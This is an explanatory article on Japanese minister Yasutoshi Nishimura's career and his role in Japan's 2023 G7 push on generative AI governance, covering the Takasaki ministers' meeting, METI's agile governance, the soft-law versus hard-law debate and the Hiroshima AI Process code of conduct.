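# Yasutoshi Nishimura and Japan's 2023 G7 push on generative AI governance

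## Who is Yasutoshi Nishimura, and why did he have a say on AI in 2023?

Yasutoshi Nishimura (born 15 October 1962) is a Japanese politician of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP). He was Minister of Economy, Trade and Industry from 10 August 2022 to 14 December 2023. In that post he and two other ministers chaired a meeting of the G7's digital and technology ministers in Takasaki, a city north-west of Tokyo, on 29 and 30 April 2023. The G7's digital ministers had last met in Germany in May 2022, according to *G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting in Takasaki, Gunma*, an official account by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC). The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT six months later, so Takasaki was the ministers' first meeting since generative AI had become a public issue. Generative AI systems produce text, images or other content in response to a prompt.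 The ministers agreed to hold further talks on the technology, and three weeks later the G7 leaders launched those talks, known as the Hiroshima AI Process, at their summit in Hiroshima.

Nishimura had a say on AI because he headed the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which deals with the companies that build and use AI systems, and because Japan chaired the G7 in 2023. He had spent his working life on industrial and economic policy, and none of the posts in his official biography concerned AI by name.

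### Career up to 2022

Nishimura comes from Akashi, in Hyogo Prefecture in western Japan. He earned a law degree from the University of Tokyo in 1985 and immediately joined the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), the predecessor of METI. According to his website's profile, *Yasutoshi Nishimura*, he attended the 1992 environment summit in Brazil, was posted to Ishikawa Prefecture in 1995 as head of the commerce and industry division, and held a director's post in 1999 in the MITI bureau for environmental protection and industrial location. While still an official, he also studied public policy at the University of Maryland, graduating in May 1992.

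He first ran for the Diet, Japan's parliament, in 2000 and lost. In November 2003 he won the Hyogo 9th district as an independent, and he later joined the LDP. He became parliamentary vice-minister for foreign affairs in 2008. In 2009, after the LDP lost power, he ran for party leader and came third, behind Sadakazu Tanigaki and Taro Kono. Kono chaired the Takasaki meeting with him in 2023. While the LDP was in opposition, Nishimura served for a year as its shadow minister for METI.

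After the party returned to government in December 2012, he rose through posts close to the prime minister. *NISHIMURA Yasutoshi*, the career list from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, shows that he served as state minister in the Cabinet Office, became deputy chief cabinet secretary in 2017, and joined the cabinet in September 2019 as minister for economic and fiscal policy. From March 2020 he was also the minister in charge of the COVID-19 response, which made him familiar to Japanese television viewers. He held both jobs until October 2021.

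Prime Minister Fumio Kishida appointed him to head the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) on 10 August 2022. His additional titles covered the economic aftermath of the Fukushima nuclear accident, the "green transformation" of the economy, industrial competitiveness and economic cooperation with Russia. Energy was the pressing issue that winter. In an article it sponsored in The ACCJ Journal, the magazine of the American Chamber of Commerce in Japan, METI named its three policy areas for the G7 year as trade, climate and energy, and digitalization. AI was one item under digitalization.

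### What METI controls, and who else had a share

METI was created in January 2001, when a reorganisation of the central government merged MITI with parts of other ministries. Its founding law gives it the mission of enhancing "the economic vitality of the private sector". It subsidises industries that the government wants to build up, which under Nishimura included chips and computing for AI. It also licenses exports of sensitive goods, so it can hold up another country's chip production. In July 2019 it tightened controls on semiconductor materials bound for South Korea. It also writes guidelines for business, which companies can ignore without legal penalty.

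Several of the questions that ChatGPT raised were outside METI's authority. The Personal Information Protection Commission, an independent regulator, handled privacy, and the Agency for Cultural Affairs, part of the education ministry, handled copyright. METI also shared digital policy with two other bodies. MIC, under Takeaki Matsumoto, oversees telecommunications, broadcasting and much of internet policy. Kono's Digital Agency, which was only created in September 2021, runs the government's own digitisation. Roughly, METI was responsible for companies, MIC for networks and the Digital Agency for the government's own systems. AI involved all three areas, so all three ministers chaired the Takasaki meeting.

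The clearest evidence of how they divided the agenda is Nishimura's message on the meeting's website, *Minister of Economy, Trade and Industry*. He wrote that METI would bring up "new forms of governance" for emerging technologies and that he would lead that discussion himself. His two examples were RegTech, software that checks whether companies comply with rules, and agile governance, METI's term for setting goals in law, leaving companies and others to find the means, and revising the rules as technology changes. The message lists AI briefly with robotics and the Internet of Things (everyday devices connected to a network) and doesn't mention ChatGPT. Nishimura's assigned part of the meeting was thus how to regulate new technology in general, and the agenda already had a place for generative AI when it was added.

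He also had a smaller platform in the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international body in which governments and experts work on the responsible use of AI. MIC and METI jointly hosted its summit in Tokyo on 21 and 22 November 2022, eight days before the release of ChatGPT, and Japan took over the chair for a year. GPAI's short biography, *Yasutoshi Nishimura*, lists him as Lead Council Co-Chair for 2022–23. The title gave him standing abroad on AI, though it is weak evidence of personal involvement. According to MIC's *Results of GPAI Summit 2022* (2022), Ayano Kunimitsu, a parliamentary vice-minister at MIC, chaired the summit's ministerial session, which brought together 24 countries and the European Union.

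### What a G7 declaration can bind

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. It has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. Members take turns holding the presidency for a year. The presiding country hosts the leaders' summit, drafts most of the texts, decides much of the agenda and arranges ministers' meetings around the summit. In 2023 Japan held ministers' meetings in fourteen fields, including finance, agriculture and digital policy.

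A ministers' meeting usually ends with a declaration, a political promise that the delegations accept by consensus. Ministers can use it to commit their governments to a common position, a plan of work or another meeting. They can also use it to request a study from an outside organisation, often the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries that does much of the G7's technical work. Leaders can then take up the declaration's wording at their summit, as they did with generative AI in 2023. But a declaration creates no legal duty for a company and no right for a citizen. If a government breaks its promise, no court can enforce it, and the other six can only complain. Ministers also cannot bind their parliaments. In April 2023 the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act, a statute with heavy fines, and the ministers at Takasaki had no power over its text.

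Lawyers call this the difference between soft law and hard law. Hard law means binding rules, such as statutes and regulations, which courts and regulators can enforce with fines, orders or prison. Soft law means guidelines, standards and codes of conduct that carry no legal penalty. A G7 declaration is soft law between governments, and a METI guideline is soft law between a ministry and companies. A declaration can encourage ministries to issue guidelines, and can also lead to hard law if a member's parliament legislates.

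Japan had already chosen a softer approach to AI at home. In 2022 METI grouped it with Singapore and the United Kingdom as countries that put AI principles into practice through soft law. Japan had long used a similar approach with other industries. In the decades of fast growth after the Second World War, MITI steered whole industries through "administrative guidance", which was advice with no legal force of its own. Companies tended to follow it because MITI also handed out licences and subsidies.

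Soft law can therefore put heavy pressure on businesses even without a legal penalty, and Nishimura had learned in 2021 that the public may object. The government was asking bars and restaurants to close temporarily because of COVID-19. On 8 July, he announced that it would ask banks to lobby customers who refused, and would ask drinks wholesalers to stop supplying them. Critics saw this as a way to put pressure on businesses through their lenders and suppliers, and the government dropped the plan within a day. Guidelines for AI companies usually have the opposite problem of being too weak, because a company that ignores them may lose nothing.

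### Japan in April 2023

By the spring of 2023, ChatGPT had set off a race among technology companies. Microsoft had agreed to invest 10 billion dollars in OpenAI and had built OpenAI's technology into Bing, and Google was adding AI to its own products. On 10 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Kishida in Tokyo on his first foreign trip since ChatGPT's launch. The Taipei Times (2023) quoted him telling reporters, "It really is amazing to see the adoption of this technology in Japan." Altman had a product to sell, so the remark is better evidence of OpenAI's interest in the Japanese market than of how many people there used ChatGPT. He said OpenAI was considering opening an office in Japan and would improve its models' Japanese.

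Kishida and Altman discussed the technology's merits, as well as privacy and copyright. At a separate meeting at LDP headquarters, Altman said he hoped Japan would play a part in making the rules, according to Arab News' *OpenAI CEO considers opening office as Japan govt eyes adoption* (2023), a Reuters report. Hirokazu Matsuno, the chief cabinet secretary and the government's main spokesman, said Japan would consider using tools such as ChatGPT to reduce officials' workload if it could resolve concerns about privacy and cybersecurity. Three days before Altman's visit, Kono had said he hoped AI would help reform the way the government works, but thought it would be hard to bring ChatGPT into public offices soon because it produced falsehoods. He also wanted the G7 digital ministers to discuss ChatGPT at the end of the month and issue a "united message". Kono, as well as Nishimura, was therefore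 publicly steering the Takasaki meeting towards generative AI.

Italy's data protection authority, by contrast, announced on 31 March that it was stopping OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI then blocked access to ChatGPT there. The authority acted under the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, which allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. Other European countries began to study similar steps. OpenAI offered changes to the Italian regulator in early April, and ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, the day before the Takasaki meeting opened.

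The Italian case left the G7 with a concrete disagreement, because Italy had just used binding law to take the product off its market while Japan, the G7 chair, was considering giving it to its civil servants. The disagreement was limited, since Italy's complaint was about personal data and its authority had not objected to generative AI as such. Japanese ministers avoided a quarrel. When reporters asked Matsuno about the ban, he said only that Japan was aware of other countries' actions, Komiya and Sugiyama reported for Reuters.

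Kishida made his position clearer on 25 April, four days before Nishimura and his fellow chairs opened the ministers' meeting. He said that Japan supported developing industrial uses of generative AI, and he had reportedly also said that the Hiroshima summit would take up "international rules" for it, according to The Daily Star's *Japan supports industrial use of AI* (2023).

### Resignation and return

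Nishimura left METI because of a political funding scandal. The LDP's largest faction, once led by the late prime minister Shinzo Abe, had passed income from fundraising parties back to its members, and neither the faction nor the members had reported it as the law requires. Prosecutors began questioning people close to lawmakers in late 2023, and news reports named Nishimura, a senior member of the faction, among the suspected recipients. He submitted his resignation on 14 December. METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023) records him saying that morning that he was taking responsibility at a time of public suspicion and did not want to delay the work of government. He did not explain his own funds, citing the investigation.

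Kishida replaced four ministers from the faction that day. Ken Saito took over METI. Matsumoto, who had chaired the Takasaki meeting for MIC, returned as internal affairs minister, replacing Junji Suzuki, another of the four. The two ministries that did most of Japan's work on AI governance changed ministers on the same day, though MIC's new minister already knew the subject.

Prosecutors did not charge Nishimura. He argued that the money was not a slush fund because he had used it only for political purposes. In an interview published by Kobe University (2024), a scholar named Fujimura rejected this defence, saying it changed the meaning of the term. The LDP punished 39 members on 4 April 2024. It suspended Nishimura's party membership for a year, the third-heaviest of eight penalties (Arab News, *Japan’s LDP punishes members over slush funds scandal*, 2024). The party based most of the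 other penalties on the sum involved, but it treated the Abe faction's executives, including Nishimura, more severely because of the positions they had held.

He kept his seat in the Diet, and his comeback began when Sanae Takaichi, whom he had backed for party leader in 2021, won that post in October 2025. She made him executive vice chairman of the LDP's Election Strategy Committee, which manages the party's candidates and campaigns. In February 2026, after the LDP's landslide in the general election, she promoted him to chairman. He was the first lawmaker with ties to the scandal to take one of the party's four key posts, according to China Daily (2026). Takaichi reappointed him on 16 September 2026 and asked him to take charge of the local elections due in spring 2027, as reported in Kobe Shimbun's *自民党新執行部発足 西村氏、選対委員長に再任 統一選「候補見極め」* (2026). The chairmanship is powerful within the party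 but carries no responsibility for AI policy.

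## What did Nishimura say about the risks of generative AI and how to regulate it?

In 2023 Nishimura named privacy, copyright and leaks of confidential information as risks of generative AI. He wanted flexible rules that drew on companies' knowledge, and he argued against imposing uniform controls in advance. METI had developed this approach, called agile governance, before he became minister. In April 2023 he also proposed that the government use ChatGPT for some of its own paperwork.

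### ChatGPT and ministers' answers in the Diet

On 11 April 2023, the day after Sam Altman met Kishida, Nishimura proposed using ChatGPT to help draft ministers' answers in the Diet. TIME explained that lawmakers submit their questions in advance and most ministers read their replies from prepared text. An opposition lawmaker, Kazuma Nakatani, had already used ChatGPT in March to write a question for Kishida and an answer to it. He read out both in committee and called ChatGPT's answer "more sincere and focused" than the prime minister's.

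Ten days later, on 21 April, Nishimura was more cautious. He said AI could be a powerful supplement, but "it is the job of humans to come up with the final answers." *ChatGPT raises host of issues over extent of usage* (2023), the Japan News article that quoted him, described him as toning down his earlier advocacy. METI left the remark out of its English excerpt from that day's press conference.

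Others objected to the whole idea. Shinji Hirai, the governor of Tottori Prefecture, had blocked ChatGPT on the prefectural office's computers. He said on 20 April that if machine-generated words became the answers to the assembly, "it means we'll have abandoned democracy." Tatsuhiko Yamamoto, a professor at Keio University, warned that AI "could effectively take over legislative power," as The Japan News reported. Nishimura's second statement only partly meets these objections. Ministers usually read out somebody else's draft, so the safeguard depends on how carefully officials check the AI's text, and an official who approves it unread has effectively left the final answer to the AI.

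On 3 April 2026, Hisashi Matsumoto, the minister for digital transformation, told an upper house committee that officials would use an AI system to help draft Diet answers. The aim was to reduce their workload, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Use AI to Help Draft Parliamentary Responses*. In fiscal 2024, 5,121 central government employees worked more than 100 hours of overtime in a month, and preparing Diet answers was one of the main reasons.

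The Digital Agency's *Investigation and analysis of parliamentary answers* demonstrates one of the tools, an application that takes an official's question in ordinary language, searches the Diet's minutes, ranks earlier answers by relevance and summarises them. Officials need those answers so that a new one does not contradict what a minister has said before. This use is close to what Nishimura described on 21 April, since the application finds and condenses material for a person who then writes the answer. The application is part of Gennai, the government's in-house AI service. In December 2025, Prime Minister Takaichi ordered that at least 100,000 officials should be able to use Gennai from May 2026, according to the Digital Agency's *ガバメントAI（源内）の取組* (2026). In June 2026 the government also tightened its rules for buying and using generative AI, including high-risk uses, according to Digital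 Watch's *Japan strengthens generative AI procurement guidelines* (2026).

### The press conference of 21 April 2023

Nishimura gave his clearest statement on regulation at the same press conference, eight days before the Takasaki meeting. A reporter asked him about the risks and possibilities of generative AI for industry. He said METI would help companies create products with AI, support the development of AI systems and strengthen computing infrastructure. He then said he was aware of concerns about infringement of privacy and copyright, and about security risks such as leaks of confidential information.

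Businesses faced these risks in everyday work in 2023. An employee could paste a client's file into ChatGPT or publish an image that resembled somebody else's work. Two of the risks, privacy and copyright, were outside METI's authority. Nishimura proposed no specific measure against any of the three. He said the G7 ministers would discuss how to spread "reliable AI systems" while balancing innovation against risk.

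Nishimura hoped to find a flexible approach to regulation that used private-sector knowledge, "rather than uniformly imposing prior controls," according to METI. A prior control is a condition that a company must meet before it offers a product. China published draft rules that month under which the authorities would review generative AI services before they opened to the public. Some participants at a World Economic Forum meeting that spring wanted a procedure like the approval of new medicines. His wording rules out such checks as a general requirement for all AI, but not for particular dangerous uses, and he was not arguing against regulation as such.

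### His statements from May to December 2023

On 11 May the AI Strategy Council, a panel of eight experts advising the government, met for the first time, with Kishida present. Nishimura sent his deputy and submitted a written statement, which the council's minutes, *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), include in full. He wrote that generative AI could make daily life more convenient and many industries more competitive, so Japan should promote its use while paying attention to safety and reliability. He also argued that Japan needed to develop large language models itself, as well as use them, to take full account of AI's risks and keep innovating.

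One of the experts gave a fuller reason for this at the meeting, arguing that a country without its own large models can only observe other people's from outside, and that safety standards based on such observation may hold back useful technology. The argument has some merit, because developers can test a model in ways that customers can't. But it also suited a ministry that was about to spend heavily on computing for AI.

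The next morning a reporter asked Nishimura what international rules on AI would mean for industry. According to METI, he replied that it was necessary to explore generative AI's potential for innovation "while considering safety and reliability," and that the ministry would work out the details. He named no specific risk this time.

The experts went much further two weeks later. In the AI Strategy Council's *AI に関する暫定的な論点整理* (2023), a provisional summary of the issues, they listed seven risks:

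1. leaks of confidential information and misuse of personal data
2. easier and more sophisticated crime
3. disinformation that destabilises society
4. more sophisticated cyberattacks
5. harm to education, for example when pupils have AI do their homework
6. copyright infringement
7. unemployment

Nishimura's three concerns of 21 April fit under the first and sixth headings. Under crime, the experts mentioned people using AI to learn how to make weapons. An annex noted the open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month halt to training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4.

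Nishimura spoke to his G7 counterparts about AI again on 1 December, at a ministers' videoconference on the results of the Hiroshima AI Process. According to METI's *G7 Digital & Tech Ministers’ Meeting Held* (2023), he said that innovation and discipline had to be balanced, and that METI and MIC were writing guidelines for businesses to help achieve this. He also said that Japan would work with other countries, including the United States, on the interoperability of AI governance, meaning national rules compatible enough for companies to operate across borders. Japan would also strengthen its own ability to develop AI. He resigned thirteen days later, before the guidelines were ready.

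None of these four statements mentions loss of human control over AI or catastrophic misuse, such as an attack with biological weapons. This is not evidence that he dismissed such dangers, because the reporters had asked him about industry, METI published only excerpts from his press conferences, and the other two statements were brief contributions to official meetings.

### How agile governance works

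The flexible approach that Nishimura recommended came from a METI study group on governance. The group published reports in July 2020, July 2021 and August 2022, according to METI's *GOVERNANCE INNOVATION 報告書の概要* (2022). METI released the third on 8 August 2022, two days before Nishimura took office. The group started from the problem that detailed rules are hard to write for technology that changes quickly. Officials know less about the technology than companies do, services cross the boundaries between industries and countries, and it is hard to say who is responsible when several automated systems interact.

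METI (2022) set out the resulting process in the third report, *Agile Governance Update*. Suppose a bank buys a chatbot for its customers from a software company, which has built it on another company's language model.

First, everyone involved sets goals. The broad ones, such as protecting basic rights, come from parliament and the constitution and change slowly. The bank sets narrower goals for its own service. It lists the people the chatbot will affect, works out the likely benefits and harms, and decides how to balance them. For example, customers would wait less for an answer, but they might get a wrong one, or their account details might leak.

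The next step is to divide up the work, which METI called "Governance of Governance". In METI's example, regulation sets the level of protection that companies must reach, and companies choose how to reach it. Customers, other businesses and the public keep judging the results. Government and industry jointly build shared infrastructure, such as systems for proving identity. Privacy law would determine how well the bank has to protect personal data, but the bank would choose the software. METI made an exception for extremely dangerous activities, such as running nuclear power plants, where it accepted that regulators might need to prescribe the details.

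The bank then designs its safeguards, which METI divided into technology, rules and organisation. The bank might remove account numbers before a message reaches the language model, forbid the software company by contract from reusing conversations, and give one department responsibility for complaints. The city of Yokosuka took similar precautions in its trial of ChatGPT, which began on 20 April 2023. It chose settings that kept outsiders from reusing what staff typed, and barred staff from entering confidential or personal information.

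Once the chatbot is running, the bank should tell outsiders what its goals are, how its safeguards work and how well it is meeting those goals. It also repeats two kinds of check:

- **Are the safeguards meeting the goals?** If the chatbot keeps quoting the wrong fees, the bank improves the system and measures the results again. The goal of accurate answers stays the same.
- **Are the goals still right?** If the software company upgrades the chatbot so that it can transfer money, a mistake could empty an account. The bank has to reconsider what it should allow the chatbot to do at all. A new law or a change in public opinion can have the same effect.

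The bank does most of the governing in this example. METI describes businesses as going from "rule-taker to rule-maker", while the government becomes a facilitator. But the government can still use binding law, certification and penalties. Agile governance is therefore compatible with hard law, though in AI debates the term often appears alongside soft law.

METI had also applied the idea to AI before Nishimura arrived. It had guidelines on putting AI principles into practice, and the study group was already referring to AI governance guidelines in January 2022. In 2023 Nishimura was extending an existing METI policy to generative AI and presenting it to the G7.

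### From guidelines to the AI Promotion Act

In April 2024, four months after Nishimura left office, MIC and METI published the guidelines he had mentioned on 1 December. The *AI Guidelines for Business* combine METI's earlier guidelines with two sets from MIC. They are voluntary and divide companies into developers, providers and business users. In the bank example, the maker of the language model is the developer, the software company is the provider and the bank is the business user. The guidelines do not apply to customers, although the companies should protect them.

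MIC and METI wrote in the preface to their *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026) that they chose soft law because legislation lags behind technology and detailed obligations might discourage innovation. In the guidelines, they recommended that companies estimate how likely and how serious a harm is, then match their precautions to it. They also promised to keep updating the guidelines in line with agile governance.

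They released version 1.2 of the AI Guidelines for Business on 31 March 2026 (Kitahama Partners, *The “AI Guidelines for Business (Ver1.2)” for fiscal year 2025 were published*, 2026). The law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026) considers the new provisions on AI agents and physical AI among the most significant changes. AI agents carry out tasks with some independence, and physical AI controls robots and other machines. For example, a bank whose chatbot can transfer money would now have guidance on agents that the earlier version lacked.

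In METI's 2022 example, binding regulation set the goals and only the means were voluntary. Under the guidelines, the goals for AI are voluntary too, except where another law, such as the privacy law, already applies.

Even after the AI Promotion Act of 2025, Japan's rules for how companies should develop and use AI are still largely soft law. The government promulgated the Act in June, and it took full effect in September. It has no penalties, as Tech Jacks Solutions' *Japan Updates AI Business Guidelines to v1.01* (2026) points out. The Act requires the government to have a national AI plan, and the cabinet adopted the first on 23 December 2025, according to the Cabinet Office (2026). Four days earlier, the government had issued a separate guideline under the Act, again to encourage voluntary efforts.

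### The dispute over soft law

The main argument for soft law is that it can be updated quickly. MIC and METI could add advice on AI agents without waiting for the Diet to pass a bill. Detailed statutes can also regulate too little or too much. In May 2023, one member of the AI Strategy Council complained that Japanese laws often defined their conditions so narrowly that they missed things that needed regulation and kept restricting things that didn't.

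But this argument for flexible rules doesn't exclude binding ones. The same member expected more laws based on broad principles, which companies would have to apply to their own circumstances, and thought reasonable legislation could help businesses by making their obligations more predictable. The council's experts likewise rejected a simple choice between hard and soft law in their May 2023 paper. They wanted the government to apply existing laws first and consider new measures where those fell short.

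Critics of soft law say it is weakly enforced. Supporters can reply that much harmful conduct is already illegal, whatever technology a person uses. The AI Strategy Council noted that laws on fraud, defamation and unauthorised computer access apply to AI too. This is a good answer when a victim knows what happened and can identify the culprit, but it works less well for hidden practices. The council's experts doubted that anyone could easily verify whether AI companies were handling personal data as they claimed.

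Relying on companies' goodwill raises a similar problem, and METI's own report gives an example. In 2021 a former Facebook employee accused the company of putting profit first while knowing that its services could do harm. The company's own research had found that 13.5 percent of teenage girls on Instagram said the service made thoughts of suicide worse. METI concluded that companies need proper oversight and that insiders need a safe way to report problems.

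Defenders of the guidelines rely on market pressure as well as goodwill. MIC and METI warned that companies could lose business if the public found their precautions inadequate. That gives a bank a good reason to fix a chatbot that quotes the wrong fees, because customers will notice, but much less reason to fix careless handling of their data, which they can't see. METI conceded in 2022 that users have difficulty finding out how companies process their data. Market pressure is therefore weakest for two of the three risks Nishimura named, privacy and leaks.

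Businesses have their own objection to tougher law. In June 2026 the government was planning a revised privacy law that would let companies use personal data for some AI development without consent, but fine those that broke the conditions. The Japan Association of New Economy (2026), a business lobby, complained that it was unclear which violations would lead to fines, and feared that companies would become too cautious. Clearer rules would answer this complaint without removing the fines.

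Politicians in Nishimura's party have moved towards a mixture of the two. In April 2026 the LDP proposed requiring operators of generative AI to explain how they prevent unauthorised imitations of anime and manga characters and how they handle training data, according to UPI (2026). In May it called for "responsible" agile governance that combines soft and hard law, according to MLex's *Japan's ruling party proposes stronger AI oversight while promoting innovation* (2026). In June seven members of the government's regulatory reform council made a similar case in *成長戦略の実現に向けた AI 時代の規制・制度改革に関する意見* (Ochiai, Nakamuro and colleagues, 2026), recommending rules based on results, new or stricter rules where the risk justified them, and stronger enforcement.

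Better enforcement would also require more people who can examine AI systems. Japan's AI Safety Institute, the government body for evaluating AI safety, had about 30 staff when the LDP urged the government to double that number. Takaichi has told ministers to aim for about 200, the size of its British counterpart, according to the Cabinet Office's *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応*.

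## What did the Takasaki meeting agree, and how did it lead to the Hiroshima AI Process?

At Takasaki the G7 digital ministers agreed that AI rules should depend on risk and that different countries' rules should be compatible, but they did not agree to make them identical. They also planned further talks on generative AI. In May the G7 leaders named those talks the Hiroshima AI Process and gave them a working group and a deadline. The main result was a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. Nishimura was one of the three chairs at Takasaki, but ministers from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications chaired the later talks on AI.

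### The meeting and its chairs

Before the ministers met in Takasaki, METI and the World Economic Forum held a Digital Transformation Summit with businesses and experts on 28 April in Shibukawa, in the same prefecture. Nishimura took part, according to METI's *“G7 Digital and Tech Ministers’ Meeting in Takasaki, Gunma” Held* (2023). A task force of experts and business representatives from G7 countries recommended an approach close to METI's agile governance. It didn't want to rely on companies' goodwill alone, so it also proposed certification, effective enforcement and legal remedies, as Hiroki Habuka, a fellow at the Washington research institute CSIS, explained in *The Path to Trustworthy AI* (2023).

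That Friday, Nishimura also said Japan's aim for the weekend was for the G7 to "agree on agile or flexible governance, rather than preemptive ..." of AI, according to Reuters' *G7 should adopt 'risk-based' AI regulation, ministers say* (2023).

The ministers then discussed six themes over two days: cross-border data flows, digital infrastructure, internet governance, emerging technologies, responsible AI, and digital competition. India, Indonesia, Ukraine, the OECD, the United Nations and the World Bank also sent representatives.

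The official accounts name Nishimura, Kono and Matsumoto as chairs of the whole meeting and do not give each session its own chair. Nishimura clearly opened the debate on emerging technologies, where he put forward four points:

1. compatible and secure digital infrastructure
2. governance that is friendly to innovation
3. digital technology and the green transition
4. future topics such as the metaverse and digital authentication

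Only the point about governance directly concerned how to regulate AI. METI also reported seven bilateral meetings, but mentioned AI by name only in its account of the one with Britain.

Kono concentrated on data flows, and in *April 30th Press Conference* he presented generative AI mainly as another reason for his data policy. It was Matsumoto who told reporters afterwards about "the need to establish appropriate rules" for AI. He may therefore have led the AI session, which would fit with his chairing the follow-up talks in September.

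### What the ministers agreed on AI

The G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2023) calls for AI policies and regulations that are "risk-based and forward-looking" and that preserve "an open and enabling environment" for developing the technology. Risk-based rules are stricter where AI could do more harm.

Members meant different things by "risk-based". Habuka pointed out that the EU's AI Act sorts systems into four categories according to their purpose and who uses them, so AI that runs critical infrastructure counts as high-risk. The risk framework from NIST, the American standards agency, instead measures risk by how likely and how serious the harm from each system would be. Habuka suspected that the meaning members shared was little more than the general principle that regulation should be necessary and proportionate.

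The ministers accepted that their "policy instruments" might vary, so the EU could pass a statute with fines and Japan could publish guidelines without either breaking the declaration. The ministers stressed interoperability to manage these differences.

The ministers set out how to pursue it in the G7's Annex 5 (2023), an action plan of about a page. They planned to encourage businesses, researchers and others to help write international technical standards and to adopt them, and to try to hold a workshop on risk assessment, auditing and possible certification. They also welcomed work with the OECD, GPAI and UNESCO on ways to measure whether AI is trustworthy.

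If Japan and France recognised the same technical standard, a company selling a chatbot in both countries could test it once and show the results to both. But the ministers set no deadlines, and Habuka noted that they had not explained how standards would connect with national law. The company could meet the standard and still have different legal duties in each country.

On generative AI, the ministers saw a need to take stock "in the near term" of its opportunities and challenges. They planned further G7 talks that could cover:

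- governance
- intellectual property, including copyright
- transparency
- disinformation, including manipulation by foreign states
- responsible use of the technology

On 21 April, Nishimura had named copyright, privacy and leaks of confidential information as three risks. Copyright is the only one of these on the list, although the ministers mentioned privacy elsewhere in their passage on AI.

This was a modest commitment, with no date and no promised result. According to MIC's *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting in Takasaki, Gunma* (2023), the ministers planned to hold the talks "as soon as possible". METI's summary of the results on AI mentioned only the action plan, not the talks.

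### The five principles

Press coverage, including The Washington Post's *G-7 digital ministers pledge to promote safe, ‘responsible AI’* (2023), also credited the ministers with five principles for using new technologies such as AI: the rule of law, due process, democracy, respect for human rights, and making use of the opportunities of innovation.

In the declaration's passage on emerging technologies, well before the one on AI, the ministers acknowledged a need for "agile, more distributed and multi-stakeholder governance and legal frameworks". Such frameworks would put the rule of law, due process, democracy and human rights into practice "while harnessing the opportunities of innovation". The ministers did not number the principles, and they presented innovation as something to pursue alongside those four. METI counted innovation as a fifth and called the list the "five principles of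 agile governance".

The press reports were roughly right, since AI is an emerging technology. But the position of the passage shows that the G7 accepted only part of Nishimura's aim. In the session he had opened, he won recognition for agile governance as an approach to digital technology in general. The ministers didn't use the word "agile" in the passage on AI. They chose "risk-based", a term the EU was also using for its binding law, and they did not reject catch-all regulation.

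### The dispute over common standards

The negotiations were tense, according to a Yomiuri Shimbun report carried by Asia News Network (2023). The newspaper obtained drafts from mid-April in which the G7 would aim for consistent AI rules. Negotiators also considered calling for countries to assess AI models under common standards, but they dropped both proposals.

Yomiuri's sources said Europe had strongly resisted the goal of consistent rules. The newspaper attributed this to European fears that Japan and the United States would hold back Europe's plans for tough regulation. The EU wanted to describe talks between governments on AI rules as a "long-term goal". The ministers eventually included "interoperability" in the declaration, at Japan's initiative.

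Japan, which preferred light regulation, wanted consistent rules, while Europe resisted them. Any rule that all seven countries could accept would probably have been looser than the AI Act, which helps explain both positions. Interoperability let the EU keep its law and gave Japan some hope that its companies wouldn't face completely unrelated requirements abroad.

The ministers did keep a weaker form of the idea of common standards. They wrote that regulations, technical standards and similar tools "can allow for the comparable assessment and evaluation of AI systems". Comparable assessment would let Japanese and French testers use different tests for a chatbot, as long as the results could be compared, instead of having to judge it by the same criteria. The ministers said only that the tools could make such assessments possible and did not promise to carry them out.

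Yomiuri's account relies on unnamed sources, and the European motive is the newspaper's interpretation, though the final wording is consistent with it. Yomiuri credits Japan as a whole with securing "interoperability", so its account is not evidence that Nishimura negotiated the word himself.

### From Takasaki to the code of conduct

The talks planned at Takasaki became an international code within six months. Nishimura was a chair only at the start:

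| Date in 2023 | What happened | Chair |
|---|---|---|
| 29–30 April | Ministers planned talks on generative AI | Kono, Matsumoto and Nishimura |
| 20 May | Leaders created the Hiroshima AI Process | Kishida |
| 7 September | Ministers published draft principles for developers | Matsumoto |
| 30 October | Leaders welcomed the principles and code of conduct | Kishida, as head of the G7 presidency |
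| 1 December | Ministers completed the wider policy framework | Suzuki |
| 6 December | Leaders endorsed the framework | Kishida |

On 20 May the leaders told their ministers to set up the process through a working group, with help from the OECD and GPAI, and to hold the discussions by the end of the year. Their list of topics was almost identical to Takasaki's. They also wanted to take stock of generative AI "immediately", as quoted by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, whereas the ministers had written "in the near term".

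The matching lists are good evidence that the Takasaki text shaped the leaders' decision. But the leaders might have acted without it, since Kishida had reportedly already planned to raise international rules for generative AI at Hiroshima.

Matsumoto chaired the next ministers' meeting, a one-hour videoconference on 7 September 2023, according to the AI Strategy Council. The OECD had prepared a report on the main risks and opportunities, based on members' input. In their G7 statement that day, the ministers listed ten possible principles for developers of advanced AI, which would form the basis of the code. As in the Takasaki compromise, the aims were shared but each country could choose how to apply them, through law, voluntary commitments or a combination.

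In their statement of 30 October 2023, the G7 leaders welcomed the finished principles and code, called on developers to commit to the code, and asked for a broader framework by the end of the year.

According to METI, Suzuki chaired the AI part of the ministers' videoconference on 1 December, and Kono chaired the part on data. Nishimura made his short statement on business guidelines and compatible rules. The ministers put four elements into the framework: the OECD report, the principles, the code, and joint projects on problems such as disinformation.

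They also extended the principles from developers to everyone who works with advanced AI, where relevant, and added a twelfth principle on digital literacy and sharing information about new risks. If a bank buys a chatbot, for example, the code is addressed to the maker of the underlying language model, but the bank should also follow whichever principles fit its role.

### What the code asks of developers

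The code contains eleven actions and is based on the principles for developers. The G7 ministers described the principles in their statement of 1 December 2023. Developers should look for and reduce risks while building a system, and track weaknesses, incidents and misuse after release. They should publish the system's capabilities, limits and inappropriate uses. They should also disclose their risk management policies, share information about incidents with governments and other developers, and protect their systems against hackers and insiders.

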